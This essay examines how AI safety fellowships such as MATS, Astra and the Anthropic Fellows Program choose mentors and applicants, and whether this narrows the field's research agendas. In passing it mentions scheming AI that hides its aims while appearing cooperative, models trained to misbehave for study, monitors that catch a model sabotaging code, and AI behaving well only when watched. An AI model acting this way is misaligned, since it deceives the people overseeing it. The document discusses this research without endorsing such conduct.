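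Labenz asked whether there was still room for someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2063, or for researchers who want to understand AI models completely rather than find methods that work soon. Kidd said there was plenty. Much of the field hopes to use AI systems to speed up safety research. If that works, AI could do decades of work in a short period, and it would help to have already started on the slow research agendas.

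His answer gives a reason to do slow research even if AGI comes early, but it relies on the currently popular view that AI systems could safely do much of this work. If researchers stopped believing this, the case for slow agendas would again depend on AGI arriving late.

MATS also leaves out campaigning, for reasons unrelated to ratings. Its tax status as a charity limits advocacy, and it wants to stay politically neutral. It does support research on what messages and standards might work.

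### A lower acceptance rate

In Summer 2022, MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor. For Winter 2026 it accepted 27%.

MATS accepted 38 of 87 mentor applicants (44%) for Winter 2024–25, based on adding up its breakdown by track; the number on its website is "around 40". For the following round, Summer 2025, 115 people applied, and a commenter counted the names of 55 mentors on the website, for a rate of 47%. That count is less reliable than an official total. If these counts are comparable, the acceptance rate stayed a little under half for two rounds and then dropped sharply in the next.

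Mentor counts for Summer 2026 differ too. In January, Kidd said 50 or 60 mentors were lined up, but MATS later gave the number as 100. He was speaking about five months before the program began, so the most likely explanation is that MATS kept adding mentors. It may also have started counting every member of the large research teams that share a stream.

An agenda can lose share in a growing program and still gain mentors. For example, an agenda with 15% of 40 mentors has six, and if its share falls to 8% as the program grows to 100 mentors, it has eight. So MATS could host more unfashionable research than before in absolute terms, even with the lower acceptance rate.

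A lower acceptance rate probably hurts an individual applicant with an unfashionable agenda, though. When MATS accepted everyone, experts' opinions of an agenda couldn't keep anybody out. At 44%, staff could fill most places with highly rated people and still take some from the band below. At 27%, with similar applicants, highly rated people could fill the whole cohort, and each diversity pick would mean turning away someone the committee rated higher. The minimum numbers Kidd described matter much more at that rate than they did in 2022.

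Some evidence suggests that the mix has moved in the expected direction. MATS staff have described an increasing pivot from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. One applicant without a technical background said that most mentors seemed to want to test a specific hypothesis, and that it was very hard to find one who would make room for simply thinking about intelligence. Neither observation shows that the lower acceptance rate was the cause. The field itself has become more empirical, and researchers with unfashionable agendas may have stopped applying, which wouldn't show up in an acceptance rate.

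People MATS turns away can try other programs, but those may be changing too. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a MATS co-director worried that PIBBSS, another AI safety research program, was moving from speculative research toward mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake, because the field needs a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS, rather than his own program, seemed the best candidate.

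### What mentors do once they are in

Mentors choose fellows from the applicants who pass MATS's central assessments. Some streams then give fellows more choice over their projects than others. In MATS's autumn cohort, one biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to propose a project, subject to his agreement, and another offers a short list to choose from. The mentors of a stream on scheming (when an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) set the general direction themselves, but didn't yet know exactly what the project would be when they wrote their description.

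Fellows in the large shared stream of MATS's summer cohort chose even later, and they could pitch their own projects. After the opening pitch session, they had about a week to try projects out before submitting their preferences. Whoever pitched a project usually became its main mentor.

The committee therefore approves people more than particular pieces of research. It rates prospective mentors some time before the fellows arrive, and a mentor who changes her mind in between can offer different research without being rated again. New ideas can thus reach fellows faster than MATS changes its mentors, and the work may change considerably from one year to the next even if the mentors stay the same. This flexibility reduces the risk of lock-in if mentors are willing to drop an agenda that has stopped looking promising. It helps much less with an agenda that no accepted mentor takes seriously,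 because only fellows are likely to propose it, and in most streams they need a mentor's agreement.

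## How applicants are selected and matched to research agendas

MATS rejects many applicants before a mentor sees their applications. The choice of mentors determines which agendas are on offer, but how MATS screens applicants affects who enters each one. It also affects whether fellows are likely to notice when their mentor's agenda stops looking promising.

### From the form to an offer

Our engineer spent a few hours on her MATS application for Winter 2027. MATS asked for her background, answers to two long questions and a few shorter ones for particular tracks, and contact details for two referees. She also took a 20-minute reasoning test.

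Because she chose the Empirical track and passed this screen, she then took tests of technical skill and "research taste", roughly a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. The coding test takes three to five hours. Empirical applicants must do well enough on these tests before they can apply to particular streams, while applicants to other tracks skip them. Each stream has its own application questions, and some applications include a research proposal. Mentors often add interviews or work tests before ranking the applicants they would take.

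MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* describes the Winter 2026 round, in which applicants filled in a short common form and then applied separately to each stream. Under that system, an unusual applicant had to impress only one mentor. Such an applicant now has to do well on general criteria first, and a mentor who would have wanted her may never see her application. But the old system took a lot of everyone's time. One applicant for Summer 2024, who interviewed with twelve mentors, recorded 31 hours of work on the application.

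The most detailed account of central review is the unsigned May 2026 analysis of MATS admissions. It seems to be an internal MATS document, because it uses individual application records and makes recommendations for the next round. Its figures may be unreliable, because they sometimes differ between pages. For example, the number of people who reached the final stage is 804 on one page and 1,059 on another.

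According to the analysis, 2,203 people applied for Summer 2026, the first cohort with central review, and 1,991 passed an initial screen by a language model. Language models then scored the applications against set criteria, and 804 people went on to apply to streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 got offers. If these numbers are right, central scoring removed almost twice as many people as the mentors did. Mentors could see a language model's recommendation on each applicant to their stream but made their own decisions.

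According to the analysis, 66 of the 108 people who had accepted offers after the final matching went to one of their top three streams, including 40 who went to their first choice. The other 42 joined a stream further down their list or one they hadn't listed, in some cases because they hadn't submitted a list. A fellow's fourth-choice stream may still be in the research agenda they wanted most.

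Matching can further amplify a change of strategy when applicants are flexible about which agenda they work on. An applicant who would be equally happy working on control or agent foundations will probably end up in control if it has thirty places and agent foundations has four. Her experience there will then make control the obvious choice for her next job.

The figures for each track are weak evidence of this, because many applicants selected both tracks. Mentors ranked 10.9% of applicants who selected the theory track and 8.7% of those who selected the empirical track, but only 5.2% of the theory group got offers, compared with 6.4% of the empirical group. The most likely explanation is that theory streams had fewer places for the applicants their mentors liked.

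### The fall in acceptance rates

Ryan Kidd gave MATS's acceptance rates in the comments on his late-2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in Summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in Summer 2025. The 2025 rate counts everyone who submitted the first form. Among applicants who completed every stage, it was about 7%.

If the 33% also leaves out people who dropped out along the way, 7% is the fairer comparison, and the rate fell by a factor of about five instead of nearly eight, which is still a large fall. In an undated comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15%, presumably between those two points. MATS now tells applicants that it selects 4–7% of them. The program grew over this period, so applications must have grown much faster than places.

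A small bias in scoring matters more when a program is this selective. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and reviewers mark down a small group of applicants with unusual backgrounds by half a standard deviation. If the program takes the top 33% of applicants, about 17% of the group get in, roughly half the normal rate. If it takes the top 5%, only 1.6% of them do, less than a third of the normal rate.

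### Experience close to the stream's topic

MATS says its strongest candidates have a record of research or skills relevant to their chosen stream. The applicant who spent 31 hours on the process similarly concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience.

The unsigned analysis gives a formula for central scoring in the empirical track. Research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Before adding these together, MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to their chosen streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant.

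Two applicants to a control stream might both get 80 out of 100 for research skills and 70 for everything else. One has already worked on control, and the other comes from a distant field. The first applicant's total is 75. The second applicant's research score drops to 48 because her field is distant, so her total is 59. Even a perfect research score would only raise her total to 65.

This formula gives full credit to applicants with the right background for a stream, even a brand-new one, but fewer people have the right background for a new stream. Newcomers gain relevant experience by working on research that other people already do, and MATS advises them to join programs such as SPAR and PIBBSS before applying. If those programs mostly offer popular agendas, most applicants with directly relevant experience will have gained it on popular agendas.

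Programs still have good reason to reward relevant experience, because a fellow who spends four of the main program's twelve weeks learning the basic tools loses a third of her research time. Whether this justifies a penalty as large as 40% depends on how quickly good researchers learn a new topic, which probably varies between streams.

A single formula also can't easily suit mentors who want different things. Mathematics made up only 7% of the total score, but mathematical skill was the best predictor of which applicants interpretability mentors ranked. Software engineering and soft skills mattered more to mentors in control and oversight. MATS may have screened out some mathematically strong people whom interpretability mentors would have liked. However, the comparison includes at most 41 people ranked by interpretability mentors, and the analysis's text contradicts its table on how control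 mentors treated mathematics.

### References from AI safety organizations

MATS also says that its strongest candidates have credible references. Teichman found in his interviews that employers in the field trust references too. In a discussion of how founders get funding on the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd said that references from top advisers are one reason many MATS alumni have succeeded.

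In the unsigned analysis, mentors ranked 19.6% of the applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who didn't. This slightly overstates the difference, because the second group includes 412 people with no recorded references, many of whom had probably dropped out or failed an earlier screen. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%. The remaining difference could still be due to something other than the reference, since people who have worked at an AI safety organization are likely to have more relevant experience and to know better what mentors want.

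A referee can usually vouch only for people she has worked with, and most of them will have worked on her agenda. An agenda with hundreds of researchers therefore produces many more useful references than one with ten. An applicant from cryptography might have an excellent reference from her professor, but a mentor who has never heard of the professor won't know how much to trust it. Former fellows who go on to supervise others also write references, which is one way selection could contribute to lock-in.

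Ignoring references would be a mistake, because a test can't easily show whether someone keeps going when a project gets stuck. Small agendas have few referees, but a program could compensate by calling professors it doesn't know. MATS contacts referees only for selected candidates in the second stage, so a call may come too late to help an applicant whose written record looked unpromising.

### Agreement about which risks matter

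According to the analysis, the Summer 2026 application also measured applicants' views of AI risk by asking them to put a set of risks in order. Each applicant got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ordering matched a reference ordering. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth.

The analysis also gives an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.646. This means that if you pick at random one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant will have the higher score about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 would mean the ranked applicant always had the higher score. The association is real but modest, and mentors didn't rank about 85% of the people in the top fifth of scores.

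Among applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track, the AUC was 0.612. This result seems too weak to support the analysis's inference that most of the effect comes from earlier screening, since the drop is small and the margins of error overlap.

None of this shows that agreeing with the reference ordering helped anyone get in, because the figures don't adjust for other differences between applicants. For example, someone who has taken an introductory course may know both how experts tend to order the risks and how to write a good application. The score isn't part of the formula for the empirical track, and MATS doesn't mention it in its public description of the Winter 2027 application. MATS does say publicly that applicants should already be familiar with the ways AI could cause harm and should care about more than a general career in AI.

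People can also agree about risks without agreeing about agendas. Two applicants might both consider loss of control over AI the greatest risk, but one might want to study the internals of models and the other to work on regulation. A program that selected for agreement about risks could still admit fellows for every agenda.

The danger would be greater if experts' views of the risks changed. Suppose a program ranked AI-enabled power grabs low in its reference ordering and used the score to reject applicants. It would admit fewer people who were especially worried about power grabs, so the field would have fewer people ready to work on the problem if experts later decided it was urgent.

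### Whether fellows understand the case for catastrophic risk

MATS has long said that it wants people with both research ability and concern about AI risk. It said in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) that its outreach and selection aimed to attract people motivated by reducing global catastrophic risk. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and on sites such as LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and the 80,000 Hours job board. Kidd once described the ideal applicant as someone with strong motivation, technical research experience and as much knowledge of the field as an introductory course provides.

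In late 2025, several people argued about whether this was still true of the fellows. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, wrote under Kidd's post that at the end of the program, half of MATS fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He thought the median fellow had got worse over several cohorts. Kidd thought the claim about half of fellows was wrong and said that measures of technical ability had consistently risen.

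Simon Lermen, a MATS fellow in Summer 2023 and Summer 2025, said Habryka's claim was "sadly somewhat true" and then discussed the program's recruitment as a separate issue. Some fellows he met in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, although he believed most were very concerned about it. In a poll he ran, a significant minority had preordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on that risk.

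The evidence is thin on both sides. Habryka and Kidd were reporting impressions, and ordering a book doesn't show that someone understands an argument. According to the unsigned analysis, MATS mentors do rate fellows on their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its mission. But in the same analysis, mentors' ratings of different qualities tend to rise and fall together, so a fellow who does good experiments may also get a high mark for knowledge.

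The evidence about technical ability is also less clear than Kidd suggested. He cited mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test. In the analysis, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would hide a real gain. Coding test scores predicted who was admitted but were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings, which is partly to be expected when most low scorers are not admitted.

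The falling acceptance rate doesn't rule out Habryka's worry that more people learn to look like what MATS wants as a place there becomes more valuable, since he would expect the rate to fall in that case. Another commenter's simpler explanation for the change in fellows was that early cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, many of whom had already applied by the time MATS grew.

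### Understanding or research execution

Kidd agreed with part of the criticism. He said that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about research execution, meaning running experiments well and finishing projects, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he saw this as a good thing. Many of the technical mentors whom Habryka rated highly also seemed to put research ability first and to think that people could learn strategy on the job.

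One commenter in Lermen's discussion made the strongest case for selecting applicants for their ability to carry out research. The commenter argued that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can pursue, and that safety research increasingly needs complicated training setups that take engineering skill to run. Some of the work, such as building tools for other researchers, doesn't require belief in existential risk. On this view, MATS should mostly let mentors choose whom they want.

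Habryka replied that a training program has no control over what people do afterward, so selecting for motivation is its best way to influence them. Someone who mainly enjoys difficult engineering can find plenty of it in making AI systems more powerful. He also thought that growing organizations pressure programs to supply people for existing roles, when the field also needs people who can lead.

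Mentors' preference for execution matters for lock-in because good execution is easiest to recognize within an established agenda. Kidd thought that the share of MATS fellows with a strong talent for connecting theory to new research had fallen, although their number had generally risen as the program grew. Such fellows could start new agendas. He also thought mentors might value strategy more as AI takes over some of the execution.

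The commenter who had defended execution later conceded that mentors may be short-sighted, because they want someone who will finish the current project. This seems right, and it explains much of the disagreement. A mentor with a twelve-week project has good reason to choose the best engineer, but what that engineer chooses to work on in five years also matters to the field. MATS could probably ask for more understanding without giving up much skill, since between 14 and 25 people apply for each one it selects.

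### How to test for understanding

Lermen suggested asking applicants basic questions without access to the internet or a language model, such as why an AI system trained by rewarding certain outcomes might come to seek power. He also suggested asking them to explain the views of a leading thinker in AI safety. The commenter who favored execution thought applicants could easily prepare for questions like these.

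A test like this could help fellows question their mentors. Suppose our engineer joins a stream that trains models to refuse dangerous requests. If she understands the argument that a capable AI system might behave well only while people are watching, she can ask whether the project would detect such a system. If she doesn't, she may judge the project only by whether the experiment works, and she is less likely to notice if researchers later find that the reason for the project was mistaken.

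The same test could narrow the field if graders looked for agreement. Applicants who had read the same forums and taken the same courses would know the expected answers. A researcher who understood the argument for power-seeking but thought it was weak might lose marks, even though she would be unusually well placed to question an agenda based on it. This could easily happen. Lermen's own standard included belief as well as understanding, since he was pessimistic about people who hadn't yet thought hard about AI and concluded that it was existentially dangerous.

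Programs would benefit from asking applicants for the best argument against the agenda they want to join, and grading how well they understand it, whatever they conclude. But a good admissions test doesn't ensure that fellows will think about strategy once they arrive. Kidd said that the strategy workshops and reading groups MATS had tried usually drew less interest than its seminars. Fellows also have to compete for funding to continue after the main program, and a finished experiment is easier to show a funder than three months of thought. One mentor spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, and recently chose fellows who seemed happy to do the same without feeling much pressure to produce something.

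## How far courses, fellowships and funders move together

A newcomer whose interests don't suit MATS can apply to another program, but this protects unpopular research only if the other programs favor different research. Suppose five programs each have a 50% chance of leaving out some agenda. If they decide independently, the chance that all five leave it out is about 3%. If they all follow the same experts, it is 50%. If these two situations are equally likely, the chance is about 27%, so the agenda loses about half of the protection that independent decisions would give it.

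### What the programs offer

People who want to run machine-learning experiments have at least two close alternatives to MATS. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, which began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

The three programs offer much the same research. MATS's Empirical track covers interpretability, evaluations, oversight, control, robustness and "model organisms", which are AI models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study how this happens. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists alignment, control, evaluations and oversight. Anthropic's program lists the same areas as MATS's, though without a separate heading for evaluations, and adds security and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter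 morally). Anthropic wants projects to fit its own research priorities.

A newcomer who prefers control to interpretability therefore has several programs to apply to, but someone interested in agent foundations has far fewer, because neither Anthropic nor Astra's empirical stream lists it. MATS does host theoretical work, including a stream at the Alignment Research Center for people with a strong mathematical background. The most similar programs wouldn't replace any theory places MATS cut, so its decisions about theory matter more.

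The programs have also added some topics at about the same time. SPAR, a part-time remote program in which newcomers work on a mentor's project for three months, added biosecurity for its Spring 2026 round. MATS opened its biosecurity track that autumn, and Astra's 2026 mentors include someone from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The programs may have separately decided to cover biosecurity as AI became more useful to people who might design pathogens. But 80,000 Hours had also said it would still cover engineered pandemics, so a newcomer would have heard a similar message at several stages.

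SPAR probably does more to add variety to AI safety research than the full-time fellowships do. It offered more than 130 projects in Spring 2026, and mentors can give as little as two hours a week. It typically looks for mentors with as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so someone with an unusual agenda can recruit help before becoming a senior researcher. MATS fellows can also start teaching what they have just learned, so some of SPAR's projects will resemble MATS's.

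Unusual projects also have to attract newcomers. In Fall 2025, the most popular project at SPAR received 249 applications and the least popular received five. SPAR says that well-known mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract more applicants, and it now labels the projects that have less competition. Five applicants may be enough for a small project, but its mentor has far fewer people to choose from.

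Governance programs differ more from the technical ones. GovAI lets fellows choose a topic after they arrive, whereas Anthropic's mentors pitch projects to fellows. But the technical programs are also moving into governance. Astra has a strategy and governance stream, and the January 2027 round of Anthropic Fellows includes a track on economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school that advertises the program to its students.

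### The same mentors in several programs

In Winter 2023–24, four of MATS's 20 research mentors also mentored for Astra. Among the 2026 mentor lists, those of MATS and Anthropic overlap most. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, the page for the large shared stream described earlier, lists 13 mentors from Anthropic. Nine of them are also among the 15 potential mentors Anthropic named for its own cohorts starting in May and July 2026. A tenth, Jack Lindsey, had already supervised Anthropic fellows. The true overlap could be larger, since Anthropic's list was incomplete.

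Thirteen people are a small part of a program with about 100 mentors. But if Anthropic's researchers lost confidence in AI control, the projects on offer would change at both programs without any decision by MATS's mentor committee. Someone who applied to both to keep her options open would be affected at both, because they share these mentors.

Astra shares fewer names with these lists. Of the 45 mentors in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, only Joe Benton is among the 13 Anthropic researchers at MATS, and his place at Astra is also part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so it isn't a separate opportunity. Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic's program and runs the Berkeley workspace where many of its fellows work. It also encourages Astra applicants to include a reference from Constellation's network. A newcomer who knows nobody in that network may be at a disadvantage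 even if her preferred mentor would be open to new people.

Counting shared mentors understates how similar the programs are, because mentors from the same organization often work on the same agenda. Five of Astra's 11 empirical mentors work at Redwood Research, which is known for its work on control. Redwood staff also mentor for MATS, which lists one of the five, Buck Shlegeris, among the people who pitch projects in the shared stream. Programs with no mentors in common could still offer nearly the same research if they recruited from the same few organizations.

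These connections can spread a new idea quickly. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, through Astra, and the scenario they began developing there became AI 2027. They then helped found the AI Futures Project, which now provides four of Astra's mentors. A stream in MATS's autumn cohort builds on AI 2027, and 80,000 Hours' first long video was about the scenario. One fellowship project thus influenced research choices at two fellowships and reached millions of people who might apply to them.

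AI 2027 was an unusual project when it began, and Astra gave its writers the time and contacts to pursue it, which is some evidence that the pipeline doesn't shut out new agendas. But anyone who thinks the scenario is misleading has reason to worry about how many stages of the pipeline took it up.

### What applicants learn first

Introductory courses influence newcomers before any mentor does. MATS suggests that applicants take BlueDot Impact's course to learn about AI safety and use the curriculum from ARENA, a training program, to improve their machine-learning engineering. Our engineer took BlueDot's course the summer she applied to MATS, so its account of the field was fresh in her mind when she chose her tracks. If the course had given two weeks to control and a paragraph to agent foundations, she could easily have passed over a theory mentor whose work would have suited her better.

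ARENA affects which agendas people can work on as well as which ones they know about. A software engineer who completes its exercises has practiced skills she needs for MATS's Empirical track. In its advice, MATS names no comparable course for the mix of mathematics and philosophy that agent-foundations mentors want, so a newcomer who prefers that work has to find her own way to prepare. This could keep the number of people working on theory small even if mentors and funders became more interested in it.

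There is little sign that taking more courses by itself helps people get into MATS. The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions counted how many kinds of prior AI safety involvement, such as courses and research programs, each Summer 2026 applicant reported. This count barely predicted whom mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. The length of time applicants had been involved was a slightly better predictor, with an AUC of 0.597, but only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants gave a usable answer.

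Courses may still have an effect despite these results. The count gives a demanding research program the same weight as a short course, and a fault in the form made the details of particular courses unreliable. If nearly every serious applicant had taken the same course, having taken it wouldn't help predict who got in, however much it had influenced them. Agreement with the reference ordering of risks was a better predictor, and a course can teach people that ordering.

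The organizations also recommend one another. MATS sends readers to 80,000 Hours' career guide, podcast and job board, and the job board lists MATS. One mid-career grantmaker said that after Coefficient Giving turned them down for a job, a former classmate who worked there sent them links to 80,000 Hours, Probably Good and another career service. The grantmaker later completed a BlueDot course, and thought this would have been very unlikely without the classmate's help. Referral networks should work this way, but they can also give people who come to the field by different routes much the same introduction.

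MATS points applicants to about 20 other programs, including PIBBSS, the technical program LASR Labs, and ERA, which MATS lists under governance. Newcomers who look through them will find more variety than at MATS alone, but they may already have taken BlueDot's course.

### How many people attend several programs

If most fellows passed through several programs, the programs would have less chance to produce different kinds of researchers. Christopher Clay compiled the best available data on this overlap by manually reviewing the profiles of 647 current and former fellows. He covered nine programs that he thought could lead directly to a job, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and PIBBSS.

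Clay found that 139 fellows, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the program he studied and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done one before and one after. Most fellows therefore seem to do only one program.

The order in which people did fellowships varied between programs. At MATS, 15.1% of fellows had done another fellowship first and 6.9% did one later. At ERA, 9.5% had done one first and 20.2% did one later, so ERA may prepare people for other fellowships more often than its reputation suggests.

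Clay also counted how often people moved directly between two programs, in either direction:

| Programs | People |
|---|---:|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |

The strongest links form two groups, with MATS exchanging people mainly with other technical programs and GovAI with other governance programs. A new fashion in technical research would probably have to reach governance fellows by some other route, such as career advice or a shared funder. The connections within governance are closer than the equal counts suggest, because 13 people are 11% of the 118 people from GovAI in the dataset but only 6% of the 218 from MATS.

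The dataset probably understates how many people do more than one program. Some people in it were still in their fellowships and had had little time to start another. Profiles can also omit short or part-time programs. Clay included well under half of the people MATS has supported, and those with detailed public profiles may differ from the rest. His nine programs didn't include Astra or Anthropic Fellows, so the data can't show how many people move between the technical fellowships whose mentors overlap. Other researchers have to ask him for the raw data because it contains personal information.

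Doing a second fellowship isn't necessarily a sign of conformity or waste. One commenter compared fellowships to funding for a career change, which might take some people three months and others six. A fellow could also use the second program to try a different agenda. Clay's counts cover which programs people attended but not whether they changed topics, so they can't show whether the second program widened their choices.

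### Common funders

Programs with different mentors can still depend on the same funders. MATS's donors in 2024 included Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy was also the largest donor to 80,000 Hours for years. If Żurek is right that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, few nonprofits in the pipeline could ignore a change in its priorities.

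How much a funder influences research agendas depends on what its grants pay for. Suppose a funder gives a fellowship $2 million. If the money is for 20 places in control research, the funder has chosen the agenda. If the fellowship can spend it on any research, the people who select mentors choose the agenda, and the funder's opinion matters mainly when the grant comes up for renewal. A large funder could support ten programs this way, and each could still have different priorities.

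MATS is closer to the second case, since its committee rates the mentors, though its advisers have included grantmakers. But when MATS defended keeping its advisers anonymous, it said the integrity of the process depended on its staff and its primary funders.

At Astra, a funder's staff influence research topics much more directly. Thirteen of the 34 strategy and governance mentors work at Coefficient Giving, and Constellation says most fellows in that stream will work on topics related to their mentor's priorities. Involving grantmakers makes sense because they read many proposals and can see which useful projects nobody has started. But a fellow who hopes to apply to Coefficient Giving later has an incentive not to tell her mentor that the funder's strategy is mistaken. Constellation welcomes independent mentors with novel research directions and expects a few fellows to pursue their own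 strategy research, which should reduce the funder's influence.

Funders can push programs in the same direction even when they let the programs choose their own agendas. One grantmaker who commented on Clay's work said fellowships were puzzling to evaluate. An obvious measure is the share of fellows who later work in AI safety, which Constellation advertises as over 80% for Astra's first cohort. If funders rely on that measure, a program that trains people for existing jobs will look better than one whose fellows need several years to develop a new theory. Programs that want to keep their funding would then have reason to favor agendas that already have job openings.

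A researcher can avoid the programs by getting a grant for independent work. MATS suggests six places to apply, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Foresight Institute. In 2024, three of the six also supported MATS, and a fourth, the platform Manifund, passed on other people's donations to it. These funders might still back a researcher MATS rejected, because they can judge a single proposal without filling a cohort. But if MATS rejected her because leading researchers doubted her agenda, the funders may well ask some of the same researchers for advice.

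## How a first project becomes a career, and how hard it is to change later

A fellow is free to change subjects after her first project, which usually lasts about three months. But by then she has skills, a draft paper, a reference and some collaborators, and most of these are more useful to people who work on the same agenda than to anyone else.

Suppose our engineer spends her twelve weeks at MATS on a control project, building a monitor that catches an AI model trying to sabotage code. She learns how control researchers set up their experiments and which earlier papers they argue about. If she gets into the extension, she will probably keep improving the monitor, because switching would mean abandoning results that are almost ready to publish. By early 2028, a control team is the obvious place for her to apply. Each step is sensible, and none requires her to ask whether control is still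 the best use of her time.

### What employers learn from a first project

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, and 63% had met a research collaborator through it. Some projects lasted much longer than the fellowship. One respondent was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project, and another had been discussing research with their mentor for almost two years.

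Fellows pick up opinions as well as skills. One respondent thought the most valuable part of MATS was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the world. This saves a newcomer a lot of time, but it also passes on the mentor's reasons for believing in an agenda, whether or not they are good. Other fellows may counteract this, because they often work on different agendas. Of the respondents, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

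The mentor's opinion matters a great deal when the fellow looks for a job, because employers trust a colleague's endorsement more than publications. The people John Teichman interviewed for MATS also said that three months is often too short to tell who can do research independently and who does well only under close supervision. An employer who is unsure about this takes less risk by hiring a fellow for work similar to what she has already done. She then gains another year or two of experience in the same area, so the next employer sees her as a specialist.

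Some of the employers wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This might make it easier to change agendas, because a control team could use an interpretability mentor's judgment of someone's independence, but only if the team knew the mentor's standards. The employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Other organizations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. A trial would give someone new to an agenda a chance to prove herself, if she could take four weeks off from her current job.

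It is unclear how much of a fellowship's benefit comes from skills and how much from references. The unsigned analysis of MATS admissions also covers an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Of the 123 respondents, 32 credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their resume, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The analysis concludes that connections and credentials mattered most and that people named skills less often, even though skills come first in its own table. The source of the benefit affects how easily people can change agendas, because an engineer who switches keeps her programming skills but loses some of the value of a resume full of control papers.

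Staying on one agenda may also be risky. The organizations in Teichman's interviews expected that within two to five years, as AI takes over more technical execution, they would need fewer junior people for it and would value research taste and strategic judgment more. Someone who spent those years running experiments that others designed could end up specializing in work that AI mostly does, with little practice at choosing research questions.

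### Where former fellows work

In the 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment work, including 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control and the other 29%, who were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent was working on making AI systems more capable. MATS later learned of two more people from the same programs who were doing so, but they had answered after the cutoff.

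The 72 respondents were 46% of about 157 MATS alumni. About 56 of the respondents (78%) were in alignment. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the true share would be about 36%, and if they had all stayed, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely. The true share is probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left AI safety have less reason to answer a survey from a program they attended two years ago, and people who had a bad time may ignore it. Some of those who stayed will also have been too busy to reply.

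More recently, MATS said in its call for applications to the Summer 2026 program, which closed on January 18, that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. By autumn, it was saying on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 worked in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It didn't explain how it calculated either number. In 2024, MATS had said it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, mostly from public information. If the newer figures come from that work, people not answering should affect them less. The drop from 80% to 75% isn't good evidence that people are leaving, since the groups and definitions differ.

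The alumni survey from 2025 is less useful for this purpose. Participation was voluntary, and the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni, according to the unsigned analysis. The text and table also conflict. In the text, 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organizations, but no cohort in the table is below 83%. In the table, 94% of one cohort of 18 people worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a company building the most advanced AI. Some jobs could count as both, but so much overlap looks more like a problem with how the answers were coded.

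Even an exact count of the people who stay in AI safety wouldn't show how many stay on the same research agenda. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows are still in the field after three years. If 65 of them work on the topic of their first project, that project largely decided their careers. If only 20 do, most have moved on and lock-in is weak. MATS would report 80% in both cases. Comparing each fellow's first project with their recent papers would show which case is closer to the truth, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

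The plans people described in the 2024 survey suggest that at least some of them change direction. One technical researcher was considering governance because so few people in that field had technical experience. Another planned to finish a project and then decide whether to stay in research. But MATS noted that interest in interpretability, a popular topic for early fellows, was common among those who planned to continue in research. We can't tell from the survey how many would have chosen it without the program.

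### Fellows who start organizations

A few former fellows have far more influence on newcomers than the rest, because they start organizations that hire and train others. MATS said in its Summer 2026 call that around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow who runs Apollo, said the organization "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He has since mentored for MATS and advised it on choosing mentors.

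Training programs carry an agenda forward most directly when their fellows found organizations. A fellow who changes her mind can change her own work, but a founder has staff to pay and funders who gave money for a particular plan. Her reputation for one kind of research also attracts applicants who want to do it. If her organization then supplies mentors, the next cohort can learn the agenda from people whose jobs depend on it.

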